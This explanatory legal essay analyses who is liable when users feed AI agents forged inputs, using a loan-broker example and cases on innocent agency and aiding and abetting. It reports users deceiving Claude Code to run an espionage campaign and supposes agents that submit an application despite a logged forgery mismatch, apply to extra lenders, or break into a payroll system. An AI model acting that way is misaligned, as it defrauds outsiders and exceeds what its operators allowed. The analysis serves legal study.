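# Knowledge, wilful blindness and liability when users give AI agents forged inputs

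## A forged payslip, an AI agent and a deceived lender

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as filing forms or sending payments. It relies on what its user supplies, so a user can defraud someone else by giving it a forged document or a false story to pass on. Few courts have ruled on an AI agent that somebody deceived, so the law on who is liable for the fraud comes mostly from older cases about human go-betweens, dishonest employees and careless companies. The deceiving user is normally guilty, just as if they had deceived the victim directly. Lawyers disagree far more about the liability of the business that runs the agent, and much of the disagreement is over what that business knew or avoided finding out.

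In this example, a loan broker runs an AI agent that collects a customer's details, prepares a loan application and submits it to lenders. A user uploads forged payslips showing a salary the user does not earn. The agent copies the salary into the application, attaches the payslips and submits both. A lender approves the loan and pays out $20,000, and the user disappears.

Small changes to these facts matter a good deal, so the example comes in four variants:

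- **Variant A.** The forgery is flawless. Nothing on the face of the payslips would make a careful reader doubt them.
- **Variant B.** The tax figures on the payslips do not add up. The agent's log contains a line recording the mismatch, the agent submits the application anyway, and nobody at the broker reads the log.
- **Variant C.** The broker's staff see a run of suspect applications from one source. They have a check that would catch more of them, but it slows approvals, and they switch it off.
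- **Variant D.** The forger is the broker's own employee.

Forged payslips of this kind are already in circulation. *Nearly one in five Australians say they used AI on loan documents* (Martin, 2026) reports a survey of 1,018 people in which bank statements, employment documents and payslips were the documents respondents most often altered. Survey answers are weak evidence of how much fraud reaches lenders, and "used AI on" could include harmless edits. *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (Information Age, 2026) states more directly that the purpose was to secure home loans. In *AI-altered loan documents put broker verification under scrutiny* (Martin, 2026), representatives of the Australian broking groups SFG and AFG warned brokers not to rely on documents that clients supply, or on lenders' technology to catch altered ones, and told them to verify at the source. For a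 payslip, that would mean checking with the employer, or perhaps the bank that received the wages, which could expose even the forgery in Variant A, where the document itself looks flawless.

### The parties, and two meanings of "principal"

The user is the person who gives the agent its task and inputs. The broker is the deployer, the business that runs the agent and offers it to users or staff. The developer is the company that built the underlying AI model. It may never have heard of this broker, and it has never seen the payslips. The lender is the victim. Real supply chains can be longer. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, also includes firms that supply training data, adapt a model to a particular trade or build the software around it. One company can also fill several of these roles.

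The broker's software is an agent because it acts. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, distinguishes "copilots", which produce content when asked, from "autopilots", which take actions towards a goal with limited human involvement. A copilot would have drafted the loan application for a human to submit, whereas the broker's agent submits it without a human who might have questioned the tax figures first.

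The word "agent" can cause confusion, and "principal" can cause more. In agency law, the principal is the person on whose behalf someone else acts. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which Kolt quotes, describes a relationship in which one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Both parties are persons, so what engineers call an AI agent is not an agent in this strict sense.

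In criminal law, the principal is the main offender. *Secondary Liability*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, defines a principal as someone who performs or causes the criminal act with the guilty mind that the offence requires. Someone who helps or encourages the principal is an accessory. Variant D involves both meanings of "principal", because the employee is the principal offender in the fraud and the broker is the employee's principal in the agency sense.

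The criminal label affects what a prosecutor must prove more than it affects the punishment. An English Act of 1861 allows a court to punish an accessory as a main offender. The American federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2 (text on GovInfo), likewise makes anyone who aids or abets a federal crime punishable as a principal. It also covers a person who wilfully causes someone else to do the act, which gives prosecutors one way to charge a user who works through an unwitting go-between.

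### Why nobody can charge or sue the agent

The agent submitted the false application, but it cannot be a defendant. Only a legal person can hold rights, owe duties, face a charge or answer a claim, and software is not a legal person in the United States or in England and Wales. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, trace the American position through two provisions. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure make the capacity to sue or be sued a threshold question, and the federal definition of "person" covers individuals, companies, partnerships and similar bodies, but not AI systems. An AI system is property, and when property does damage, the claimant looks for its owner or keeper, as with a dog.

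Criminal law adds further obstacles. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a model for state legislatures, defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, and an "act" as a bodily movement. Software meets neither definition, and it lacks the culpable state of mind that the Code requires for ordinary offences.

Corporations appear on these lists, so legal personality does not depend on being human. Legislatures and courts gave companies the status because it was useful, and in principle they could do the same for AI agents. Some American states have moved to rule this out. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 as the first to legislate. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with an act, summarised by the legislative tracker FastDemocracy,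 under which "person" in the state's code does not include artificial intelligence, a software program or any type of machine. One motive behind such laws is to keep humans accountable. The essay *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* doubts that they achieve this, on the ground that existing law can already hold several parties responsible for one harm. A right to sue the agent would be worth nothing to the lender unless somebody had also given the agent money to pay with.

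English law reaches the same result without a statute. The Law Commission writes that AI systems can be neither sued nor prosecuted. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, agreed in July 2026. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that AI cannot owe duties or incur liability in its own right, but that victims still have remedies under established rules such as contract and negligence.

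According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), vicarious liability, which makes one person answer for another's wrong without any fault of their own, requires a wrongdoer who is personally liable. The broker can therefore be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses the agent, but not for the agent itself. The statement does not bind any court. It also covers only non-deliberate harms under private law, according to its drafters' summary, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues). A forger's deliberate fraud therefore falls outside it, though a broker's carelessness may fall within it.

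Because the agent itself cannot be held liable, every question about it becomes a question about a person or company involved with it. On states of mind, the Law Commission says a court must ask whether the relevant person had the knowledge, not whether the AI system had it.

### Crimes, civil claims and the ladder of mental states

The lender's loss can lead to two kinds of case. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes to punish and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the lender sues, usually to get its money back, and need only show that its version is more likely than not to be true. The same facts can support both, and a broker who could not be convicted may still owe the lender $20,000.

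The two also require different states of mind. Most serious crimes need something worse than carelessness, but carelessness is enough for a negligence claim if the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. Whether a broker owes a lender that duty is open to real dispute. Some civil claims require more than carelessness. An English claimant who sues over the receipt of misapplied trust property, for instance, must show that the recipient knew of the breach of trust.

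In *Borden v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court used the *Model Penal Code*'s definitions to set out four culpable mental states in criminal law, from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

A person acts with purpose when their conscious object is to cause the result. The user who forges payslips acts with purpose because they intend the payslips to deceive the lender. A person acts knowingly when they are aware that a fact exists, or are practically certain that a result will follow, whether or not they want it. A clerk at the broker who recognises the payslips as fakes but accepts them anyway, not caring what the lender does, acts knowingly but not with purpose.

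A person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. The harm need not be likely. The plurality opinion in *Borden* gives the example of a motorist speeding through a crowded area, whose chance of hitting anybody may be far below 50%. A broker could thus be reckless about a batch of applications even if most of them were honest. A negligent person is unaware of the risk but should have noticed it. Criminal negligence under the Code requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, while an ordinary lapse is enough for a civil claim.

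Wilful blindness means strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. It doesn't fit neatly under either knowledge or recklessness, but many rules treat it as knowledge.

Under the Code, proof of a more culpable mental state satisfies a rule that requires a less culpable one, so a broker who knew about the forgery also meets the mental requirement for an offence of recklessness. The Code makes recklessness the minimum where a statute names no mental state. The mental state required can add years to a sentence. Charles Borden pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon, which carried a maximum of ten years. He would have faced a minimum of fifteen if an earlier conviction for reckless assault had counted as a "violent felony", but the court held that recklessness was not enough.

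Actual statutes are less tidy. US federal law uses dozens of terms for mental states, often without defining them, according to *Mens Rea*, an overview by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. The wording also varies between English offences. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, for example, covers certain false statements made "knowingly or recklessly" to induce someone into a financial agreement, so it does not cover statements that are merely careless.

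The broker's place on the ladder depends on the variant. In Variant A the broker probably has no guilty mind, and the question is whether it was careless to trust the user's own documents. A lender's lawyer could cite the Australian advice to verify at the source. In Variant B no human ever had the thought that the tax figures were wrong, although it was written in the broker's records. Variant C looks worse for the broker because its staff saw the pattern and responded by removing a safeguard. Recklessness is at least arguable, and perhaps wilful blindness. In Variant D somebody inside the business acted purposely, and the dispute is over whether that person's state of mind counts as the company's.

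### Why the deployer matters when the user is guilty

A conviction does not repay the lender, and a civil judgment repays it only if somebody can find the user and the user has money. The user may have signed up under a false name, live in a country whose courts will not help, or have spent the $20,000 and own nothing else. If lenders collected in full from only one such user in twenty, a $20,000 claim would be worth $1,000 on average, before legal fees. The broker, by contrast, has an office, a bank account and very possibly insurance.

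Writers on AI often describe a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm that no human intended or could foresee. One scenario in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) involves an anonymous user whose intentions nobody can establish. The gap in the broker example is that the lender has no defendant within reach, even though somebody plainly intended the harm and the legal theory for convicting that person is sound.

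That explains why victims will go after deployers, but it does not show that they should win. The broker did not forge anything or keep the money, and the lender could have rung the employer. The Law Commission makes the general point that some harms leave nobody liable even when only humans are involved, so a gap calls for reform only if it is unsatisfactory given the law's purposes in imposing liability.

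The largest documented case of users deceiving an AI agent about their purpose involved espionage rather than loan fraud. In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected suspicious activity on Claude Code, its agent for programming work. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, Anthropic attributed the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The users had lied to the agent about who they were and what the work was for. They targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI performed 80 to 90% of the campaign, with people stepping in only at a handful of decisions.

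The forged input here was a story rather than a document, but the parties were in the same positions. The users meant to do harm, the agent could have no guilty mind, and the victims were outsiders who had never dealt with it. Anthropic was both developer and deployer. Over the ten days after the discovery, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, which is roughly the opposite of what the broker's staff do in Variant C. Those steps don't bring the users within reach of a civil court. An organisation seeking compensation would have little prospect of collecting from a group sponsored by a foreign state, and would soon ask its lawyers about suing the company that ran the agent.

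## The user who forges the input

The user who uploads forged payslips never deals with the lender. The agent copies the salary into the form and sends it, so a defence lawyer could argue that the user lied only to a piece of software. Criminal courts met this argument long before computers, in cases where the go-between was a person who had no idea what was going on. They answered it with a doctrine called innocent agency, under which someone who commits a crime through an unwitting intermediary is guilty of it as the main offender. Applied to the payslips, the reasoning goes like this:

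1. The user has the state of mind that the offence requires. For fraud, that usually means dishonesty and an intention to gain money or cause a loss.
2. The user causes an intermediary to do the act, which here is sending a false salary to a lender.
3. The intermediary acts without that state of mind and so commits no crime.
4. The law treats the act as the user's own.

The doctrine filled a gap in the law on accomplices. Traditionally, an accessory could be guilty only if someone else was guilty as principal. A dupe commits no crime, so without the doctrine, the person who tricked the dupe would have had no crime to be an accessory to. The doctrine is settled where the intermediary is human, but applying it to software means applying an old rule to new facts.

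### Two English cases

In *R v Michael* (1840), Catherine Michael wanted her baby son dead. According to LexPlug's *People v. Acosta*, a brief of the case under a mistaken title, she gave his nurse about an ounce of laudanum, told her it was medicine and asked her to give him a teaspoonful every night. The nurse thought he did not need it and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. Another child found it and gave the baby some, and he died. Michael argued that the child had caused the death. According to Legum's *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867*, the court answered that the child was merely an involuntary agent and that it was as though Michael had administered the poison herself.

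The nurse Michael had chosen never gave the baby the poison. A child did, which Michael had not planned. The case is useful for software because one agent often hands part of a job to another. If the broker's agent passes the application to a second agent for filing, the user's position is the same whether or not they knew the second agent existed.

The other leading case is *Regina v Cogan and Another* (1975), usually known as *Cogan and Leak*. Leak arranged for Cogan to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent, but Cogan believed that she did. The Court of Appeal held that this belief, however unreasonable, was a defence for Cogan under the law of the time, but it upheld Leak's conviction. It reasoned that Cogan's body had been "the instrument for the necessary physical act" and that Leak was "using him as a means to procure a criminal purpose". Both men had appealed against convictions,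 and only Cogan's appeal on this point succeeded, so Krook is wrong to write that Cogan was never charged.

*Cogan and Leak* is a weaker authority than *Michael*. The court gave two explanations of Leak's guilt: he had procured the act as an accessory, and he had committed the crime himself through an innocent man. The second is a problem because a husband was then immune from conviction for raping his wife. Australia's federal Criminal Code implicitly rejects the decision for that reason, according to the Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Innocent agency*. Under the Code, a court attributes the innocent person's conduct to the defendant and then checks whether the defendant could have committed the offence by doing the same thing. Leak could not have, but a user who forges payslips could, because anybody can commit fraud.

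### The American statutes

Under section 2(b) of title 18 of the US Code, in the official text on GovInfo, a person who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as a principal if the act would be a federal offence when "directly performed by him or another". The revision notes published with the section (GPO, 2011) describe someone who brings about an essential part of a crime through "an innocent agent or instrumentality". Congress added the words "willfully" and "or another" in 1951 (Justia, *2018 US Code*, 2018). Because of the word "willfully", the section does not cover people who set an illegal act in motion by accident.

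Section 2.06(2)(a) of the *Model Penal Code* deals with the same situation in states that follow it. It makes a person accountable for the conduct of "an innocent or irresponsible person" if they cause that conduct while having the state of mind that the offence requires. According to a criminal law textbook on vLex, the Code requires causation explicitly, whereas the common law does so implicitly. The user must therefore have caused the agent to send the false application, not merely hoped that it would. Uploading the payslips with an instruction to apply for a loan plainly meets that requirement.

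State legislatures have copied the wording closely. Delaware's version, reproduced in LegalFix's *Liability for the conduct of another* (2019), covers causing "an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in conduct constituting the offense". Kentucky's version, according to FindLaw's *Liability for conduct of innocent or irresponsible person*, defines such a person to include anyone who is not guilty because of a legal incapacity, because they did not know of the defendant's criminal purpose, or because of anything else that rules out the necessary state of mind.

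### Whether software can be an innocent agent

An AI agent fits most of Kentucky's definition because it has no legal capacity and the law does not recognise a guilty mind in it. But these statutes require a "person", and software is not one under the *Model Penal Code*. The word "conduct" is also a problem. In the Code's definitions, which Open Casebook's *Appendix* reprints, conduct means an action or omission "and its accompanying state of mind". An action must be a bodily movement, though it can be involuntary, like a sleepwalker's, and a program's output involves no bodily movement.

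A prosecutor could ask a court to read "person" loosely, arguing that the drafters of these statutes were thinking about guilt, not software. That argument would probably fail, because American courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It would be even harder to make in Tennessee, where an act of April 2026 excludes AI from the meaning of "person".

Section 2(b) leaves much more room for AI agents because it refers to an act that somebody causes "to be done" and does not name who or what must do it. The word "instrumentality" in the revision notes is not limited to people either, although the notes are a guide to Congress's intention and not part of the law. In England, judges created the doctrine of innocent agency, so no statutory wording requires the agent to be a "person". The decided cases concern humans, but the reasoning in *Michael* does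 not depend on what the child understood.

None of this lets the user escape liability, which can be established more simply. If the agent is not a person, it is a tool, and a person who commits a crime with a tool commits it directly. When a fraudster schedules a fraudulent email for the following morning, nobody asks whether the mail server is an innocent person. Here the user types and uploads the material, intending to produce the false application. To avoid liability, the user would have to show that the agent is too much like a person to be a tool but not enough like one to be an innocent agent, and it is hard to see what legal category would be left.

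The tool analysis is usually better for software. It does not require stretching statutes, and it matches the law's treatment of AI systems as property. But the choice between the two analyses matters for some offences, chiefly those that only certain people can commit.

In *United States of America v. William Ruffin* (1979), the federal appeals court in New York applied section 2(b) to a defendant who lacked the status that the underlying offence required. A federal statute punished officers, employees and others connected with agencies that received certain anti-poverty funds if they stole or fraudulently obtained the money. Ruffin had no such connection, but he caused an innocent person who did to commit the prohibited act. The court held that section 2(b) covered this conduct and affirmed his conviction.

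Some offences can be committed only by someone who holds a particular office or licence, and an AI agent holds neither. Suppose an offence applies only to a bank officer who certifies a false loan file. A user who tricks a human officer into signing could be guilty under the reasoning in *Ruffin*. If the user instead tricks the bank's AI agent into issuing the same certificate, no officer is involved. Treating the agent as the user's tool does not help the prosecutor, because the user is not an officer either. The prosecutor would need a different charge, most obviously ordinary fraud. In Australia, the same problem arises even when the user tricks a human official. The Attorney-General's Department explains that innocent agency does not allow a court to convict an outsider of an offence that only a federal official can commit.

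Some charges are also unavailable when no second person is involved. Krook writes that a user who orders an AI agent to carry out a crime would be liable as an accessory or for conspiracy. That may be right when other people join in, but both labels look wrong when there is only one user and one agent. An accessory ordinarily needs a principal, and a conspiracy needs at least two people who agree. The lone user of the loan broker's agent is the principal and cannot have conspired with it. This makes little difference to the prosecution when the fraud succeeds, but it would rule out a conspiracy charge, which is useful against plans that fail early.

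### When the only one deceived is a machine

Fraud presents a special problem because it is a crime of deception. Older English offences punished people who obtained property by deception, and lawyers doubted that anyone could deceive a machine. In the example, the problem does not arise if a human at the lender reads the application and approves the loan. But if the lender uses software for that too, the broker's agent can send a false salary to a lending system and obtain the $20,000 without deceiving any human.

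Section 2 of the UK's *Fraud Act 2006* makes it an offence to make a false representation dishonestly, intending to make a gain or to cause loss or a risk of loss. Under section 2(5), a person can make a representation by sending it to a machine or program that handles communications, "with or without human intervention". The explanatory notes give the example of a person typing a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. According to the notes, the Law Commission had thought the provision unnecessary, even though it was unclear whether anyone could make a representation to a machine. The government included it anyway and kept the wording general, because it saw no reason to treat a false statement to software differently from one that somebody sends by post and nobody reads.

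The offence also depends on what the user does and intends, not on the effect. According to the notes, it does not matter whether the merchant who accepts a misused credit card is deceived, and the intended gain or loss need not happen. An AI agent that takes in documents and prepares applications is a system designed to receive and respond to communications, so the user very probably commits the offence when uploading the forged payslips, before the lender has received anything. The user would still be guilty if the broker's agent rejected them. An English prosecutor therefore has little need to rely on innocent agency in a case like this, and can charge the user directly for the lie to the agent.

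Section 2(5) applies to one English offence and does not settle what "deceive" means elsewhere. The problem is less likely to arise under the main American charge, wire fraud under 18 U.S.C. § 1343, because that offence punishes a scheme to defraud that uses electronic communications. The scheme is the user's, and the intended victim is the lender, whichever of the lender's systems reads the form.

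### An agent that does more than the user wanted

Suppose the user wants one loan of $20,000, and the agent, whose task is to get the customer funded, sends the forged payslips to five lenders. All five pay, so the user, who had one fraud in mind, receives $100,000.

The user's instructions matter to liability for the extra applications. "Find me a loan" naturally covers approaching several lenders, so those applications are part of what the user started. If the user told the agent to apply to one named lender, a defence lawyer has an argument about the other four applications, but not about the first or the original lie to the agent. *Michael* would help the prosecution to a point, because it shows that an unexpected route to the intended harm does not excuse the person who started it. But the only death in that case was the one Michael intended, so there was no additional harm to account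 for.

It is harder to hold the user liable for a crime they did not intend. For example, the agent might guess a password, get into the employer's payroll system and plant a record to match the payslips, when the user meant only to defraud a lender. The user would not be guilty of an offence that requires intentional unauthorised access, but might be guilty of one that requires only recklessness if they knew that the agent sometimes did such things and went ahead anyway.

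Krook offers a more severe rule, under which a user who intends one crime is responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as a possible outcome. The foresight test comes from *Chan Wing-siu* (1985), a decision on criminals who act together. In *R v Jogee* (2016) the UK Supreme Court held that this test was a mistake. A jury can now treat foresight of what an accomplice may do as evidence of intention, but not as a substitute for it. In any case, an AI agent is not an accomplice, so the prosecutor has to prove the user's state of mind for each offence in the ordinary way.

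### An agent that flags a problem and carries on

In Variant B the agent logs the mismatch in the tax figures and submits the application anyway. A human clerk who did the same after realising that the payslips were forged would no longer be an innocent agent. The clerk would be an offender in their own right, and the user might be an accessory to the clerk's crime.

Even that makes no practical difference in federal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Aiding, Abetting, and the Like* (2014) explains that section 2(b) covers defendants who work through "witting or unwitting intermediaries", whether guilty or innocent. In England the user gains nothing either, because an accessory faces the same punishment as a principal.

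When the agent is software, the user's position does not change, because the agent cannot be an offender, whatever its log shows. The user might argue instead that the agent broke the chain of causation between the upload and the loss by deciding to proceed despite a warning. Courts sometimes accept that another person's free and informed choice breaks the chain. That principle rests on respect for human choice, however, and a court that regards the agent as property has no reason to extend it to a program. The user's argument is also weakened by the fact that the program did exactly what the user wanted.

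A flag is more likely to hurt the user than to help. Suppose the agent displays the mismatch and asks the user to confirm that the payslips are genuine, and the user clicks "yes". The user has now lied a second time, after a specific warning, and the log records when. Krook notes that prompts and chat logs could serve as evidence against a criminal user, and cites a 2025 order in the *New York Times* litigation against Microsoft as authority that a court can require their preservation. The effect of the same log entry on the broker's liability is much harder to determine, because that dispute is about whether anybody knew of the forgery.

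### The user who did not ask

Some users supply forgeries that someone else made. A borrower may buy an "income document package" from a stranger online, or forward a property valuation that a friend arranged. It is hard to believe that a borrower did not know payslips in their own name were false, because people know roughly what they earn. But they may not know that a valuation or a letter from somebody else's employer is forged.

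The English offence can cover a user who only suspects that an input is forged, because an untrue statement counts as a false representation even if the person making it knows only that it "might be" untrue. A borrower who thinks a valuation is probably genuine but may well be fake, and sends it without asking, meets that part of the test. The prosecutor must still prove dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss. A borrower who never doubted the valuation is not guilty of this offence, even if they were careless.

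American law reaches a similar result in a different way. A person who acts through an innocent agent must still have the mental state that the underlying crime requires, which for federal fraud is generally an intent to defraud. Wilful blindness may substitute for knowledge of the forgery, but merely failing to check is not wilful blindness.

The forger is usually guilty even if the borrower is innocent. The friend who fabricated the valuation has then acted through two intermediaries, an unsuspecting human and software, and under the reasoning in *Michael* the friend is guilty despite both.

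### How much is left of the responsibility gap

Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about AI agents and crime. Krook assesses whether the user, the agent, the developer or a human helper would be liable in each of five scenarios, which gives twenty outcomes. Only the user who deliberately gets an agent to commit a crime is clearly liable. Liability depends on knowledge, intention or negligence in ten of the other outcomes, and Krook finds no liability in the remaining nine.

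The innocent agents in this analysis are mainly people. Krook considers AI agents that hire humans through online labour platforms and split a crime into harmless-looking jobs. In one example, an agent plans a terrorist attack and pays different people, each of whom may be innocent, to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage and buy tickets to a sporting event. A platform called RentAHuman already lets AI agents post jobs for people, though the one Krook quotes, from February 2026, only asked someone to bring a man a Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. The broker example reverses the roles, with a human deceiving the software.

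The gap is much smaller when the user forged the input, as the right-hand column of this table shows. That column applies the rules on innocent agency and tools to each scenario.

| Scenario | Krook on the user | If a user forged the input |
|---|---|---|
| An agent told to "make me lots of money" sets up a pyramid scheme | Not liable | Guilty of the intended fraud, probably not of an unrelated crime that the agent added |
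| A user has an agent help to rob a bank | Liable | Guilty |
| The user's identity is hidden | Not liable | Guilty, if the police can find them |
| Several users instruct one agent | Depends on intention | Those who knew of the forgery and took part are guilty |
| One agent passes work to many others | Depends on intention | Guilty, however many agents handle the document |

Forgery makes a user's intention easier to describe and prove. A vague prompt is consistent with many purposes, and Krook is right that a court might never learn which one an anonymous user had. But a payslip with an invented salary has few innocent explanations. Investigators would still have to find a hidden user, and changing the law on guilt would not solve that problem.

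The count of twenty also overstates the gap. Five of the outcomes concern the AI agent itself, which cannot be liable on any facts, and these make up more than half of the nine in which Krook finds no liability. The tables have no row for deployers, such as a loan broker that neither built the model nor wrote the prompt. Krook's proposals for reform, which include strict liability for some users and developers, mostly leave deployers out too.

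### A developer's rules and a presidential order

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, places part of the responsibility for harm on users who supply false context. The doctrine of innocent agency also treats the deceiver as the wrongdoer, but criminal law does not divide guilt between wrongdoers. The forger is fully guilty of the fraud, and would be just as guilty if the broker were guilty too. If only part of the responsibility shifts to the user, the rest must fall on a company or on nobody, since software cannot bear responsibility in law.

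Critics in Lawfare object that the constitution sets up a hierarchy of "principals" (a third sense of the word) with Anthropic at the top, while leaving the implications for developers and end users "thinly specified". The lender would object, more basically, that it never agreed to the document and that one company's account of who is responsible does not bind a victim or a court.

Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) and signed on 2 June, also addresses people who misuse AI. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcement of three named statutes, on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, along with other applicable criminal laws. Section 4 limits this priority to people who use AI to access or damage a computer illegally, or who use AI during such illegal access to further another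 crime, so it does not cover all AI fraud.

A customer who signs in to the broker's website and uploads a false payslip has not obviously broken into anything, so the loan fraud probably falls outside the priority. The priority would cover it if the customer had first sent an AI agent into an employer's payroll system to steal genuine payslips to copy, because the order expressly includes using AI agents to take data unlawfully for later criminal use. The priority would also cover the state-sponsored users who deceived Claude Code in 2025. The order creates no new offence, and prosecutors can charge wire fraud over the payslips without it. Section 4 places no duty on the business that runs an agent, and under section 5 the order gives the lender no right it could enforce against the government.

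## The view that a deployer is liable only if it meant to help

There are four main views of when the broker should be liable for the user's fraud, ranging from liability only for deliberate help to liability without fault. On the narrowest view, the broker is liable only if it intended the fraud to succeed. Carelessness would not be enough, nor would knowing that some customers forge their payslips.

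The first argument for this view is that the user lied to the broker too. The fraud may even hurt the broker, since a lender that discovers it may reclaim the commission or refuse the broker's future applications. Most of the broker's customers are also honest. Suppose it handles 10,000 applications a month, and its managers are sure that about 1% contain a forgery. They know they will pass on roughly 100 frauds, but not which ones. If that knowledge made the broker a party to all 100, it could stay innocent only by closing down. Banks and phone companies would be in the same position, because they also know that some of their customers are criminals.

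The punishment is another reason to require intention. Because federal law punishes a helper as a principal, a broker convicted of aiding the fraud would face the same maximum sentence as the forger. That is hard to defend if the broker only provided its ordinary service to somebody who deceived it. Under a rule that requires intention, such a business would not be liable.

### An act, and an intention that the crime succeed

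Aiding and abetting is the American term for helping someone else commit a crime. In the US Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), Justice Thomas wrote that criminal law requires the helper to take an affirmative act with the intent to facilitate the offence. He also quoted the appeals judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1938 that the helper must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". A getaway driver meets both the act and intent requirements, while a passer-by who watches the robbery and doesn't call the police meets neither.

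The US Supreme Court refined the test in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), where Mexico accused seven American gun manufacturers of aiding illegal sales to traffickers. The court ruled unanimously for the manufacturers. In passages reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, it explained that defendants are usually liable for aiding specific wrongful acts, and that anyone accused of aiding a whole category of crime must have taken part in a "pervasive, systemic, and culpable" way. A failure to act rarely counts as aiding unless the defendant had a separate duty to act, and routine business that happens to help a criminal now and then usually does not count either.

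The broker's agent filled in the form and sent it, so the broker has clearly done an affirmative act. Liability on this view therefore depends almost entirely on whether the broker meant to help.

English criminal law also requires an accessory to intend to assist or encourage the crime, but the accessory need not want the crime to happen. In *R v Jogee*, the UK Supreme Court gave the example of an arms supplier, who may intend to assist a buyer without wanting the buyer to commit a particular offence. An English prosecutor would therefore find it easier than an American one to convict a clerk who knowingly helps a forger but does not care whether the lender pays.

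### A nightclub attack and three social media companies

*Taamneh* arose from an attack on New Year's Day 2017, when a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that lets victims of terrorism recover from anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that ISIS used the companies' platforms to recruit and raise money, that recommendation algorithms spread its material, and that the companies knew this and did too little about it.

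All nine justices agreed that the claim failed. The companies had built platforms open to everybody, with algorithms that treated ISIS content like any other content, and then at most "stood back and watched". The family did not allege that anyone had planned the attack on the platforms, or even that the gunman had used them. The court also found that the companies had no duty to cut off customers they discovered were using the service for illicit ends, though it said such a duty might exist in other situations.

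The result would help a broker, but some of the court's reasoning would weaken its defence. Under the court's sliding scale, a court can infer conscious participation more readily when the help is direct and extraordinary, but needs stronger proof of a guilty mind when the help is remote. The social media companies carried most material without inspecting it, and their link to the shooting was remote. The broker's agent gives the false salary directly to the lender that loses the money, so the broker would find it difficult to claim that it was merely passive.

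That closeness still does not supply a guilty mind, and if nobody at the broker suspected anything, there is none for the sliding scale to add to.

### Cox and the 163,148 notices

The Supreme Court went further in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026 (reproduced on FindLaw). Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music owners sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection used to share copyrighted music illegally. Cox sent warnings, suspended some accounts and in theory could terminate a subscriber after thirteen notices. Sony pointed out that Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement in that period and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it.

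A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a recalculation of the damages but upheld Cox's liability for contributing to the infringement, reasoning that it is enough to supply a product while knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intention in just two ways:

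- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, as some file-sharing companies once did by marketing their software for that purpose.
- **A tailored service.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Cox had done neither, since it had discouraged infringement, at least formally, and people use internet connections for many purposes. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority seems to have rejected a test that appeals courts had used for more than fifty years, under which a defendant was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

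Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed that there are only two routes to liability. She thought ordinary aiding and abetting should remain available in copyright cases, and that a court can sometimes infer intention from knowledge. Her example is a person who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone with it. The law can treat that person as intending the shooting, even if they would have preferred that nobody got hurt.

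Cox escaped liability under this approach because it knew too little about who was infringing. A notice identified a connection but not the person using it, who might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. A loan broker usually knows more, since each application carries a name, an employer and a bank account. The name may be false, but the broker can still tell which user account keeps sending suspect payslips. A broker that relied on Sotomayor's reasoning would therefore have a weaker defence than Cox had.

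### How far Cox reaches into fraud

*Cox* is a copyright case and does not set the rule for fraud. The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and the majority was unwilling to extend a form of liability that Congress had not put in the statute. Congress has expressly made people liable for aiding and abetting federal crimes. A prosecutor who charged a broker with aiding wire fraud would have to prove intent, but could use any evidence of it and would not need to show inducement or a tailored service.

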